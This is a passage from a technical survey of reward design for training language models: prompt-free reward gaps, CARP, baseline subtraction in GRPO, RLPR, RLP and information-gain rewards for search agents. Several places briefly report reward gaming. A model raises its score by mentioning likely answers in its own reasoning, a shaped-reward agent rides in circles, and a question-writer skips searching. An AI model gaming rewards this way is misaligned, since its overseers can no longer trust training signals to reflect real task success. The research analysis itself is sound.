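Mao and colleagues use the prompt-free reward to compare the two responses in a pair. During training, they keep recalculating the gap between the two rewards with the current reward model. The model trains on the pair now if the gap is small or negative, and the pair goes back into the dataset for later if the gap is large. They set the cut-off by sorting recent gaps into two clusters, and it moves as the model changes.

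A negative prompt-free gap means the model's general preference, independent of the prompt, favors the response that humans rejected. Training on such a pair helps, either by weakening that preference or by teaching the model something about the prompt. If the gap is large and positive, the model would score the chosen response higher under almost any prompt, so more training on the pair may only strengthen a bias.

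Mao and colleagues first tried this on a dataset in which the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs. With ordinary training, the prompt-free gap rose sharply for those pairs and fell for the others, as expected if the model was learning to reward length. Ordering the data largely prevented this. It also raised accuracy from 50.6% to 55.8% on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

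In a second test, they added copies of some pairs with the preference reversed and a line in the prompt asking for the longest or shortest possible response. The labels would contradict each other if a model ignored the prompts. Accuracy on RewardBench was 46.4% with ordinary training, 51.6% with ordering and 52.0% for a model that never saw the added pairs. Guessing gets 50%, so these small models had learned little that carried over to RewardBench, and the score gaps are the better evidence.

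The gains with larger models and ordinary data are more convincing. A reward model built on Llama 3 8B rose from 72% to 82% on RewardBench, and one built on Mistral 7B rose from 66% to 75%. RRM, another method, which adds mismatched prompts and responses to the training data, reached 77% with Llama and 70% with Mistral.

Mao and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of 32 responses, and compared the chosen responses with a reference model's on AlpacaEval 2. Ordering raised the win rate from 45.1% to 48.3%, and the length-corrected win rate from 35.8% to 44.7%. The larger gain after the correction suggests that much of what the method removes is a preference for long responses. When they used the reward models to train a language model, its score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, rose from 7.83 to 8.44 on the first turn and from 6.51 to 8.03 on the second. These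 scores show that the reward models improved, but they don't directly show that the models rely more on the prompt, because none of the benchmarks involves swapping prompts.

### Rebuilding the prompt from the response

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that if a response addresses a prompt, a reader should be able to infer the prompt from it. The paper's method, CARP, therefore scores a response by how well it predicts the prompt, much as the log ratio ranks answers by how well they predict the evidence.

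CARP represents each prompt by a list of numbers taken from inside a language model, and each response by a small set of active features. A simple decoder learns to predict the prompt's numbers from the response's features. It trains on 20,000 prompts, each with four responses written by different people and models, so that the content the responses share stands out from their differences in style. The prediction error is the alignment score, and a lower error means the response reveals more about its prompt.

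As a check, Lu and colleagues rewrote good responses to be longer or more flattering, and the original had the lower error in 87.7% of cases. But when they compared chosen responses with rejected ones, the chosen response had the lower error only 48.7% of the time, which is about chance. They see this as a sign that the score adds information human labels don't contain. It also means the score can't be used to distinguish a good answer from a bad one when both are on topic.

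The method therefore uses the error only to adjust the Bradley–Terry loss. It adds a multiple of the difference in error (chosen minus rejected) to the score gap before computing the loss. If the chosen response has the lower error, this reduces the gap used in the loss, so the reward model has to widen the actual gap further. If the chosen response has the higher error, a smaller gap is enough.

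This made the reward model better at detecting when a response went off topic. Lu and colleagues compared lengthened responses that stayed on topic with lengthened ones that drifted slightly. The ordinary 9-billion-parameter model preferred the on-topic version 50.0% of the time, and the CARP model did so 64.2% of the time. Overall accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%.

The next table compares both methods by category, in percent, before and after. The last column is the plain average of the four categories.

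| Method and base model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering, Llama 3 8B | 93 → 96 | 50 → 59 | 67 → 81 | 78 → 89 | 72 → 82 |
| Ordering, Mistral 7B | 90 → 94 | 49 → 56 | 60 → 69 | 69 → 81 | 66 → 75 |
| CARP, Gemma 2 9B | 96 → 95 | 63 → 69 | 90 → 88 | 83 → 90 | 83 → 85 |
| CARP, Gemma 2 2B | 98 → 97 | 55 → 59 | 83 → 79 | 66 → 72 | 76 → 77 |

CARP lowered the safety scores of both models. A refusal contains little that is specific to the request, while a harmful answer follows the request closely, so the harmful answer gets the better alignment score. Lu and colleagues anticipated this and switched the adjustment off for the most extreme cases, about 7% of the training pairs, but the safety scores still fell.

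Ordering the data raised safety scores instead. Its starting scores were much lower and had more room to rise, which makes the comparison less reliable.

### What belongs in the prompt-free part

Mao and colleagues describe a large prompt-free gap as prejudice. It often is, but some qualities, such as clear writing or the absence of instructions for making a poison, make a response better under nearly any prompt. A good reward model should therefore have a prompt-free gap between a clear response and a garbled one.

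Full subtraction would remove these good preferences along with the bad ones. In the example with gaps of +3 and +1, the reward model preferred the same response under both prompts. After subtraction the gaps are +1 and −1, so its preference under the second prompt has reversed. The reversal may be a correction if the 2 points came from length, but if they came from clarity, the model now prefers the garbled response. The neutrality condition makes such reversals hard to avoid, because unless the gap is the same under every prompt, each response must score higher than the other under some prompts.

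Mao and colleagues don't use the prompt-related part as the score, because they doubt that real rewards divide neatly into a sum. Their finished reward model still gives a single score that includes the prompt-free part. Postponing pairs with large prompt-free gaps loses little when the model already ranks them correctly, because a pair with a total gap of 3 affects training only about a tenth as much as a pair with a gap of 0. But a pair can return to the dataset only a limited number of times, so the method never trains on pairs that stay above the cut-off.

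A narrower remedy is to remove only the biases one can name. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does this for length, flattery and formatting. A small second network tries to predict the named property from the reward model's internal state, and training penalizes the reward model when the prediction succeeds. This leaves clarity and harmlessness alone, at least where they don't correlate with the named property, but it does nothing about a bias nobody has listed. Even length is hard to treat purely as a bias, since people often choose longer responses because they contain more information.

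## When does subtracting a baseline change what reinforcement learning teaches?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, gets a numerical reward for each and becomes more likely to produce the ones that scored well. Researchers sometimes subtract a no-evidence baseline from these rewards so that the model gets credit only for what its reasoning added. A biased reward does harm only when a model trains on it, so this correction helps only if it changes the updates to the model's weights. Subtracting the baseline can change what the model learns or have no effect, depending on what the baseline varies with.

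Policy-gradient methods, the usual choice for language models, move the weights in this direction:

average over sampled outputs of R(y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an output, R(y) is its reward and π(y | x) is the probability the model gave it. The gradient, ∇, is the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. Training makes each sampled output more probable in proportion to its reward. If all the rewards are positive, training raises the probability of even the poor outputs it samples, and favors the good ones only by raising theirs more. That makes learning noisy, so practitioners subtract a baseline from the reward and train on the remainder, called the advantage.

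In group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and their mean reward serves as the baseline:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

*What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that comparing responses to the same prompt cancels out the prompt's difficulty. If every response in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

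### When the baseline cancels

Suppose we subtract a number b(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the output. On average, this changes the gradient by

Σ π(y | x) × b(x) × ∇ log π(y | x) = b(x) × Σ ∇π(y | x) = b(x) × ∇1 = 0

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. The first step uses the fact that ∇ log π equals ∇π / π. The second uses the fact that the probabilities always add up to 1, so their total can't change. A baseline of this kind therefore leaves the expected gradient as it was.

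Subtracting a baseline can reduce the noise in the gradient even when it leaves the average unchanged. Take a model that chooses between outputs A and B with equal probability, and whose only parameter is the log odds of A. Its ∇ log π is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If the reward is 11 for A and 10 for B, a single sample gives a gradient of +5.5 or −5.0, and the average is +0.25. After we subtract 10.5 from both rewards, either sample gives exactly +0.25.

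With groups, even this benefit disappears. Subtracting b(x) from every reward in a group also lowers the group mean by b(x), so each advantage stays the same in every batch, and not just on average. The standard deviation doesn't change either. (A response's own reward is part of the group mean, so strictly speaking this baseline does depend on the output. *Le Critique* (2026) notes that the effect is only to multiply every advantage by a constant, compared with using the mean of the other responses. With eight responses the constant is 7/8.)

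The proof assumes b(x) is fixed during each update. If b(x) were the model's own probability of answering correctly without reasoning, and training also followed the gradient of b(x), the model could raise its reward by getting worse at answering directly. Neither of the two main methods below does this.

### When the baseline depends on the output

Context-aware decoding subtracts a different amount for each possible answer, and a reward can do the same. Let p_with and p_without be a fixed model's probabilities for an answer with and without the evidence. Suppose we train a second model, π, to maximise

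average of [(1 + α) log p_with(y) − α log p_without(y)] + entropy of π

The entropy, −Σ π(y) log π(y), is larger when the probabilities are more spread out, so this term stops the model from always giving the same answer. Now define

q(y) = p_with(y)^(1+α) × p_without(y)^(−α) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the q(y) add up to 1. The expression in square brackets equals log q(y) + log Z, so the whole objective becomes

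log Z − Σ π(y) log [π(y) / q(y)]

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and q, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The best π is therefore q, the context-aware decoding distribution. In the earlier example with three answers, training with α = 1 would make B the most probable answer instead of A. If the subtracted term had been the same for all three answers, it would have cancelled against Z and left q unchanged.

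Training and context-aware decoding match exactly for a single token or a fixed list of answers. For longer text, the results can differ because training rescales the probabilities of whole answers, while context-aware decoding rescales probabilities at every token.

One can make an output-dependent baseline harmless by adding back the average gradient it removes, but this is easy to get wrong in practice. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, examined methods for simulated control tasks that subtracted a baseline depending on both the situation and the action. The methods' inventors credited the good results to lower noise, but Tucker and colleagues found that the learned baselines reduced noise no further than ordinary ones that ignored the action. They then read the code of three such methods and found that the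 gains came from departures from the published formulas that biased the gradient.

### Rewarding the probability of the correct answer

A program can mark a numerical answer right or wrong, but it often rejects a correct answer in free text. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, measured how well a rule-based checker ranked correct responses above incorrect ones, where guessing would score 0.50. It scored 0.95 on maths and only 0.61 on general questions. Their method, RLPR, does without a checker. It lets the model reason, replaces the model's answer with the reference answer, and reads off the probabilities that the model gives to the reference answer's tokens:

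r = average token probability of the reference answer, given the question and the reasoning

r′ = the same average, given only the question

reward = r − r′, clipped to between 0 and 1

Both averages lie between 0 and 1, so their difference can't exceed 1 and only the lower limit has any effect. The reward is r − r′ if that is positive, and 0 otherwise.

Here the reasoning is the evidence, and r′ is the no-evidence baseline. Yu and colleagues subtract r′ to remove what the question and the reference answer contribute to the score by themselves. But the method trains with GRPO, and r′ is the same for all eight responses that the model writes to a question, so the subtraction cancels, apart from the effect of clipping. Yu and colleagues make a similar point about dividing by the length of the reference answer, which they note is redundant because GRPO rescales each group anyway.

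RLPR also drops questions whose rewards have a low standard deviation, using a cut-off that changes during training. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so without this filter it would turn tiny differences between responses with almost equal rewards into full-sized advantages.

The researchers trained on about 77,000 questions outside mathematics. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, three of them mathematical.

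| Model | Before training | Rule-based reward | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 19.9 | 25.3 | 26.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 35.6 | 38.5 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9 | 52.6 | 53.6 |

On Qwen, RLPR also beat General Reasoner (52.0), which trains a separate model to check answers, and VeriFree (49.4), which rewards the probability of the whole reference answer without subtracting such a baseline. The researchers then removed parts of RLPR one at a time and tested Qwen on TheoremQA, a set of science problems that require theorems, and Minerva, a set of math problems.

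| Version | TheoremQA | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Full RLPR | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| Raw r as the reward | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| No filtering of questions | 52.5 | 55.1 |
| No averaging over tokens | 33.5 | 34.2 |

Averaging the token probabilities matters most. Without it, the model ended up below its starting scores of 41.4 and 37.6. Yu and colleagues compare an answer with token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 to one with 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The second answer's product is five times as large, while the average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55.

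The second row uses raw r, without the full method's subtraction or clipping, so it doesn't test the subtraction alone. Yu and colleagues still take it as evidence that subtracting r′ works.

### What clipping does

Suppose that r′ is 0.50 and the model writes four responses.

| Response | r | Advantage from r | r − r′ | Advantage from r − r′ | Clipped reward | Advantage from clipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
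| 1 | 0.10 | −1.62 | −0.40 | −1.62 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.44 | +0.16 | −0.06 | +0.16 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0.48 | +0.37 | −0.02 | +0.37 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.62 | +1.10 | +0.12 | +1.10 | 0.12 | +1.73 |

Subtraction alone changes nothing, but clipping turns a strict ranking into a three-way tie for last place. Training now makes responses 2 and 3 less likely, although they were better than average before clipping. Response 1, whose reasoning nearly ruled out the correct answer, is penalized no more than response 3, whose reasoning did hardly any harm.

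Clipping also gives GRPO a standard it otherwise lacks. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that GRPO only compares responses with one another, so the best of a bad group still gets a positive advantage. With clipping, a response gets a positive reward only if its reasoning beats a direct answer. If none does, all the rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the question, even if some responses were much better than others.

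Clipping can change which strategy is best, because it isn't linear. Suppose one style of reasoning always raises the answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.60. Another raises it to 0.90 half the time and lowers it to 0.10 the other half, and the model can't tell in advance which will happen. The steady style has the higher average probability, 0.60 against 0.50. But its clipped reward is 0.10, while the risky style averages 0.20 because its failures get a reward of 0 instead of −0.40. Training on the clipped reward would therefore favour the risky style.

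The baseline also affects which questions the model trains on. If the model can already answer a question directly, with r′ at 0.95, the reward can't exceed 0.05. The rewards will be close together, so the filter will probably drop the question. Training less on such questions may well be useful, but that benefit is separate from removing bias within a question.

Filtering out groups with identical rewards also changes the training signal. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) derives the effect for rewards of 0 or 1. With eight responses per group and a 10% success rate, its formula gives a wrong response an average advantage of −0.17 (before dividing by the standard deviation), compared with −0.09 if every group counts. The filtered average is further from zero because it excludes all-wrong groups, where a wrong response has an advantage of 0.

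The gains of 2.7 and 2.4 points over raw r must therefore come from the clipping, its effect on the filter, or chance. With the 747 TheoremQA questions used here, the sampling error on one score is up to about 1.8 points, so chance may account for part of the gains. A run with r − r′ and no clipping would be a useful check because it should match the run with raw r except for random variation.

### Rewarding thoughts during pretraining

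Most developers begin reinforcement learning only after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, apply it near the end of that stage. Their method, RLP, picks one random position in a document and has the model write a thought about what comes next. It then compares two predictions of the actual next token:

reward = log p(next token | text so far, thought) − log p̄(next token | text so far)

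The second probability comes from a copy of the model that predicts without thinking first. After each update, the copy's weights become 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the main model's, so the copy changes slowly. The reward is the log ratio of the two probabilities, with the thought as the evidence. Averaged over the possible next tokens, the reward equals how much the thought improves prediction relative to the copy.

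For each position, the model writes 16 thoughts, and the advantage of each is

advantage = 16/15 × (reward − mean reward of the 16 thoughts)

The copy isn't given the thoughts, so its log probability is the same for all 16 and cancels. RLP doesn't clip the rewards or divide by their standard deviation. It does clip how far each update can move the probabilities of the thought's tokens, but only after the baseline has cancelled. Under the published algorithm, then, deleting the copy wouldn't change what the model learns.

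Hatamizadeh and colleagues give the copy a larger role, writing that its lag discourages the model from gaming the reward and that a copy without lag would make the reward collapse towards zero. Those arguments apply to the size of the reward, which is useful for monitoring whether thoughts help, but not to the advantages, which depend only on how the 16 thoughts compare with one another.

A test of how quickly the copy updates fits this reading. The researchers had the copy keep 99%, 99.5%, 99.9% or 99.95% of its old weights at each step, and average accuracy was 38.8%, 39.2%, 39.5% and 39.2%, respectively. They describe this as a bell-shaped curve with a clear peak. If the code follows the published algorithm, the setting can't affect training, so the differences of up to 0.7 points are run-to-run variation. The code may instead differ from the algorithm, as Tucker and colleagues found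 with the older methods.

None of this means that RLP fails. The table shows average accuracy on maths and science benchmarks. "Post-training" refers to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are the same for every version of a model.

| Model | Without RLP | With RLP | Without RLP, after post-training | With RLP, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.3 | 36.0 | 39.3 | 42.5 |
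| Nemotron-Nano-12B | 42.8 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.7 | 65.0 | – | – |

Ordinary pretraining on the same text brought the smallest model only to 30.9 before post-training and 39.9 after it. Writing thoughts takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also gave ordinary pretraining about 35 times as much text to match the computation. In that comparison, RLP scored 43.4 and ordinary pretraining scored 38.0.

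The 12-billion-parameter model gained 18.5 points from 250 million tokens, after already training on 19.8 trillion. It probably learned to reason before answering and so made better use of what it knew, since it seems unlikely to have learned so much science from so little text. That would explain why the gap shrank to 2.8 points after post-training, which also teaches reasoning.

The length of the thoughts had by far the largest effect in the other tests on Qwen3-1.7B. Average accuracy was 42.2% when thoughts could run to 2,048 tokens, 24.7% at 512 and 11.5% at 64. The untrained model scored 34.0%, so the thoughtless copy evidently did not prevent training from making the model worse. Varying the number of thoughts per position from 4 to 32 mattered much less, with accuracy staying between 41.4% and 42.2%.

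The gains therefore come from rewarding thoughts by the log probability of the next token and comparing them within a group. Hatamizadeh and colleagues accept that the best of 16 thoughts gets a positive advantage even when all 16 make the prediction worse, and they defend this with an example. Four equally likely thoughts have rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30. One update shifts probability towards the last two and raises the expected reward from −0.55 to −0.53. Repeated updates may eventually produce thoughts that help. Clipping these rewards at 0, as RLPR does, would have made all four equal, and the model would have learned nothing from them.

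Neither the example nor the algorithm teaches the model when to skip thinking. RLP requires every thought to have at least one token. To learn whether a thought is worth having, the model would need the empty thought as one of the options in the group. Subtracting the copy's score from all the others does not substitute for including that option.

### Likelihood rewards without the second run

If subtracting the answer's probability without reasoning adds nothing, similar rewards should work without that step. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) tested several rewards that leave it out, using small Qwen and Llama models. Most of these rewards used the probability or log probability of the reference answer after the reasoning, minus the average for other responses to the same question. On maths questions with short answers, all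 of them did slightly better than right-or-wrong rewards when the model always chose its most probable token.

With long answers, such as proofs, only the log-probability rewards still worked. A model that gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.9 gives the whole answer a probability of less than one in a billion. That is too close to zero to be a useful reward, but its logarithm, about −21, is usable. Switching from probability to log probability therefore changes what the model learns, while subtracting a constant for each question does not.

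Even with log-probability rewards, the models' reasoning shrank to almost nothing when the answers were long, and the models ended up about as good as ones trained to give the answers directly. Rewarding only the improvement over a no-reasoning baseline wouldn't prevent this, because the baseline is the same for every response and would cancel out.

*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) also tested a plain log-probability reward with GRPO. On four general benchmarks, this reward raised average accuracy from 31.2% to 36.4%, compared with 34.6% for right-or-wrong rewards. On seven maths and science benchmarks, both rewards raised it from 28.8% to 31.5%.

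### Baselines that don't cancel

Piao and Park then included a subtraction that does depend on the output. For each token of the model's reasoning, they take its log probability when the correct answer is in the prompt and subtract its log probability under the original model without the answer. Tokens that become more likely when the answer is known get extra credit, although the adjustments average to zero over each response.

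By itself, this addition lowered accuracy on the general benchmarks from 36.4% to 34.3% and made training unstable. It helped only after Piao and Park capped extreme values and prevented the adjustment from reversing the sign of a response's advantage. Accuracy then rose to 37.0% on the general benchmarks and 34.0% on maths and science. The cap affected fewer than 5% of tokens, so a few extreme log ratios had caused most of the damage. Piao and Park acknowledge that some tokens may also score well because they give away or repeat the answer.

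In a method for legal questions, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LEGAL∆*, base the subtraction on the answer the model actually gave:

reward = correctness × σ(0.2 × gain)

The gain is the answer's average logit after reasoning minus its average logit without reasoning, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. A correct answer gets half of the full reward if the gain is 0, 73% if it is 5 and 27% if it is −5. This baseline varies with the sampled answer. Even when two responses give the same answer, the baseline doesn't cancel, because of σ and the multiplication.

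With this factor, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 73.5% on five legal tasks, compared with 70.5% without it. Most of the gain came from predicting prison sentences, where accuracy rose from 56.2% to 67.1%. But removing the whole factor doesn't show whether the subtraction helped, because the factor also rewards confidence after reasoning. A fairer comparison would keep the curve and drop only the run without reasoning. Raw logits are also an awkward measure of confidence, because they can all rise together without changing any probability.

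The subtraction has an obvious purpose in one recent reward. *P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores the steps of a model's reasoning against a reference solution, which the model wrote earlier while shown the correct answer. For every step but the last, it takes each possible remainder of the reference solution and computes the log ratio of its probability given the reasoning so far to its probability given a masked version of that reasoning. The step's score is the largest of these log ratios.

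Suppose a long remainder has a log probability of −20 with the reasoning and −30 with the masked version, while a short one has −2 and −3. Without subtraction, the method would choose the short remainder because short texts are more probable. With subtraction, the long remainder scores 10 and the short one scores 1, so the method chooses the long one. The baseline doesn't cancel because it differs between remainders and the method takes the maximum after subtracting.

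Zhong and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic and sorting. Their method scored 70.7%, compared with 68.4% without the step scores. RLPR scored 67.6%, slightly below the 68.4% for GRPO with a reward for word overlap with the reference answer, which needs no second run. They fine-tuned all of these models before reinforcement learning; without fine-tuning, the same GRPO training reached only 61.5%. The step scores include the subtraction, the maximum and the reference solution, so the 2.3-point gain is their combined effect.

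## How are models rewarded for finding and using evidence?

In most of the rewards described so far, the evidence was the model's own reasoning. A search agent is a language model that instead finds evidence by querying a search engine and reading the results before it answers a question. The usual reward depends only on the final answer, so useful and pointless searches in the same attempt get the same credit. If every attempt at a question fails, the model learns nothing from group-relative training, even when one of its searches found the right page.

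One remedy is to compare the agent's searches with a simple search. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, train one model to search and leave a second, frozen model to write the answers. The search model's reward is

reward = accuracy with the documents s3 chose − accuracy with the top three results for the question itself

Accuracy on one question is 0 or 1, so the reward could be −1, 0 or 1. To save computing time, the researchers calculate the second term, the baseline, in advance and train only on questions where it is 0. This leaves 70,286 of 169,615 questions, of which s3 needed only about 2,400. On these questions, subtracting the baseline changes nothing, and its effect would have cancelled on average anyway because it depends only on the question. The baseline affects training only by selecting questions that a simple search doesn't solve. This selection also removes every case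 where the reward could be −1, so s3 never learns from spoiling an answer that the simple search would have got right.

The table gives average accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks. Search-R1 is an earlier agent trained on 170,000 questions, used here only to find documents.

| Model writing the answers | Simple search | Search-R1 (7B) | s3 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.5 | 54.0 | 56.1 |
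| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.6 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 51.1 | 57.8 | 58.9 |

The small training set is impressive, but we can't tell from the comparison how much the filter contributed. Search-R1 trained a single model to both search and answer, so the two methods differ in more than their choice of training questions. Search-R1 also beat s3 on MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, which require facts from several documents, whichever of the three answering models s3 used.

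### Rewarding every search

s3 gives one reward for a whole series of searches. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization*, reward each turn separately. Their method, IGPO, uses the rise in the correct answer's probability, which Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *A²TGPO*, write as

reward for turn t = P(correct answer | everything up to turn t) − P(correct answer | everything up to turn t − 1)

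The probability is a geometric mean over the answer's tokens, so longer answers aren't at a disadvantage. The last turn, in which the model answers, gets the usual reward for correctness instead.

Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.2 before any search, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 after the first, second and third searches.

| Search | Before | After | Gain | Gain in log probability | This gain plus later ones |
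|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.92 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.22 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.5 | +0.81 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 0.7 | 1.50 | |

The gains add up to the last probability minus the first, 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, because the intermediate values cancel. Gains in log probability also add up to the last value minus the first, but by that measure the first search ranks above the third.

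The second search lowered the probability. This can happen when retrieved text misleads the model, as *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) points out. But the second search may have turned up a name that the third one needed. IGPO credits each turn with its own gain and those of later turns, so the second search receives +0.4.

Gains were larger for correct answers in *CIGPO* (2026), which applies a similar reward to agents that read evidence over several turns. The total gain per attempt averaged 4.06 for correct attempts and 2.10 for wrong ones that followed the required format. This only weakly supports the method, because a model that ends up giving the correct answer a high probability will usually give that answer. *CIGPO* also notes that the questions with high gains may have been easier.

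### Does the extra reward change the goal?

Adding rewards for progress can backfire. *ELLA* (2021) recalls an experiment in which a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles around its goal, collecting a reward again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that one kind of extra reward is safe. Assign any number Φ, called a potential, to each state, and for each move from state s to state s′ add

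extra reward = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. The best policy stays the same whatever Φ is. A cyclist who rides in a circle gains nothing (with γ = 1), because the potential falls on the way out by as much as it rises on the way back. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains the result another way: the extra reward lowers the value of every action available in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards, no other kind of change is safe in general.

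IGPO's gains look like potential-based rewards with γ = 1 and the correct answer's probability as the potential. But for tasks that end, the potential must also be zero in every final state, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026). In the example, this would mean a reward of −0.9 when the model answers. The extra rewards would then total −0.2 for every attempt at the question, no matter how the searches went.

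IGPO has no such final deduction, so it also rewards the model for ending with a high probability for the correct answer. This can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy answers correctly 70% of the time with an average final probability of 0.6, and another answers correctly 60% of the time with an average of 0.9. The first is better if only correctness is rewarded, but adding the gains puts the second ahead, at 1.5 versus 1.3 (before subtracting the same starting probability from both). Such conflicts are probably uncommon, because policies that end with a higher probability for the correct answer usually also answer correctly more often.

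Omitting the deduction also makes the method useful when every attempt fails, because an attempt that found the right page still scores above one that found nothing. With the deduction, each search's extra credit would be minus the probability before that search. That probability is fixed before the model writes its query, so by the proof in the previous section, the extra credit would not change the average update. *TIPS* takes its probabilities from a teacher model and describes its rewards as potential-based and policy-invariant. It reports that exact-match accuracy rose by 11.8% relative to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

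### Normalising the gains

IGPO also normalises the turn rewards by pooling them across all attempts at a question, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If a second attempt goes from 0.2 to 0.9 in one search, the pool is 0.3, −0.1, 0.5 and 0.7, leaving out the rewards for the final answers, and its mean is 0.35. After subtracting the mean from each gain, the three-search attempt totals −0.35 and the one-search attempt +0.35, though both started and ended with the same probabilities.

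In effect, each search now carries a penalty of 0.35. A penalty might usefully discourage needless searching, but this one depends on how the other attempts went. If the mean were negative, extra searches would earn a bonus. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses for each step can favour longer attempts.

Chen and colleagues instead compare each gain only with gains at the same turn in other attempts. This makes sense because early and late searches start from different amounts of evidence, but the normalised gains no longer add up to the total change in probability. Suppose an attempt's gains are +0.3, −0.1 and +0.5, which raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.9. If the average gain at every turn is 0 and the standard deviations are 0.3, 0.05 and 0.5, the normalised gains are +1, −2 and +1, which add up to 0. Despite losing the theoretical guarantee, their method,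 which also changes how far each update can go, beat existing reinforcement learning methods by an average of 1.75 points on multi-hop questions and 1.69 on simpler ones.

### When the model doing the scoring changes

The probabilities usually come from the model in training, so they change as it learns. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee holds even when the potential changes over time. The intermediate probabilities still have to cancel when the gains in each attempt are added up. Suppose an updated model takes over after the first search and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 where the old one gave 0.5. If the second gain is measured from the new figure, the gains are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5, which total 0.6 instead of 0.7. The missing 0.1 comes from the update, not the searches.

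*Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a method called ECA, which scores each batch of attempts with one frozen copy of the model. ECA also addresses a more practical problem with IGPO, which measures the probability after text the model wrote itself. The model can raise that probability by mentioning likely answers in its reasoning, even if the search found nothing. ECA gives the frozen copy only the question and the retrieved documents, so a search can earn credit only by adding a document.

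The reward has two versions. ECA-Horizon uses the full change in average log probability per token, while ECA-Step first limits each search's change to between −2 and +2. If three searches change the log probability by +4, −3 and 0, the full total is +1. With the limit, the total is 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, so the useful first search gets no credit. ECA-Horizon raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks by 1.03 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 4.80 points for a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with rewarding only the final answer.

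### Comparing with random documents

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, don't use the state before the search as the baseline. They keep the model's query and replace the search results, along with the model's summary of them, by results and a summary from another question:

gain = log P(answer | real results) − average of log P(answer | random results)

Both terms are per-token averages, and the second is also averaged over three random replacements. Leaving the space empty instead would shorten the prompt, which could change the probability for reasons unrelated to the search. The gain is credited only to the words of the query, in addition to the usual credit for the whole attempt.

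With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, IG-Search averaged 43.0% on seven benchmarks, compared with 40.3% without the gain. The researchers also tested other baselines:

| Baseline | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random results and summary | 43.0% |
| Random results, real summary | 42.8% |
| Lowest-ranked results for the same query | 41.4% |
| Nothing | 40.3% |
| No gain reward at all | 40.3% |

Using an empty baseline was therefore no better than leaving out the reward. The lowest-ranked results probably did worse than random ones because they were still somewhat related to the question.

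The choice of baseline matters partly because IG-Search treats gains and losses differently. It ignores any value between −0.5 and 0.5, multiplies the remaining losses by 0.1 and compresses very large values, so changing the baseline can change which of these rules apply to a search.

The adjustments are needed because when the losses counted in full, the model searched less and less, and accuracy fell to 39.1%. A good query can also score badly because the model already knew the answer. In one example, the model searched for the year the Eiffel Tower was completed. The results correctly gave 1889 but also mentioned 1887, and the log probability of "1889" was −0.42 with these results and −0.18 with random documents. The query's gain was therefore −0.24, small enough for the method to ignore. This fixes the training signal for that query, but the cut-off doesn't distinguish searches for known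 facts from searches that were only slightly useful.

### Subtracting the best shortcut

Researchers also use the comparison to train a model that writes practice questions for a search agent. Earlier systems rewarded such models for writing questions that the agent found hard. *Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced one of these systems, Dr. Zero, with two question-writing models. One of them wrote nearly all of its supposed multi-hop questions without searching, and 96.4% of the answers were already in the passage it started from.

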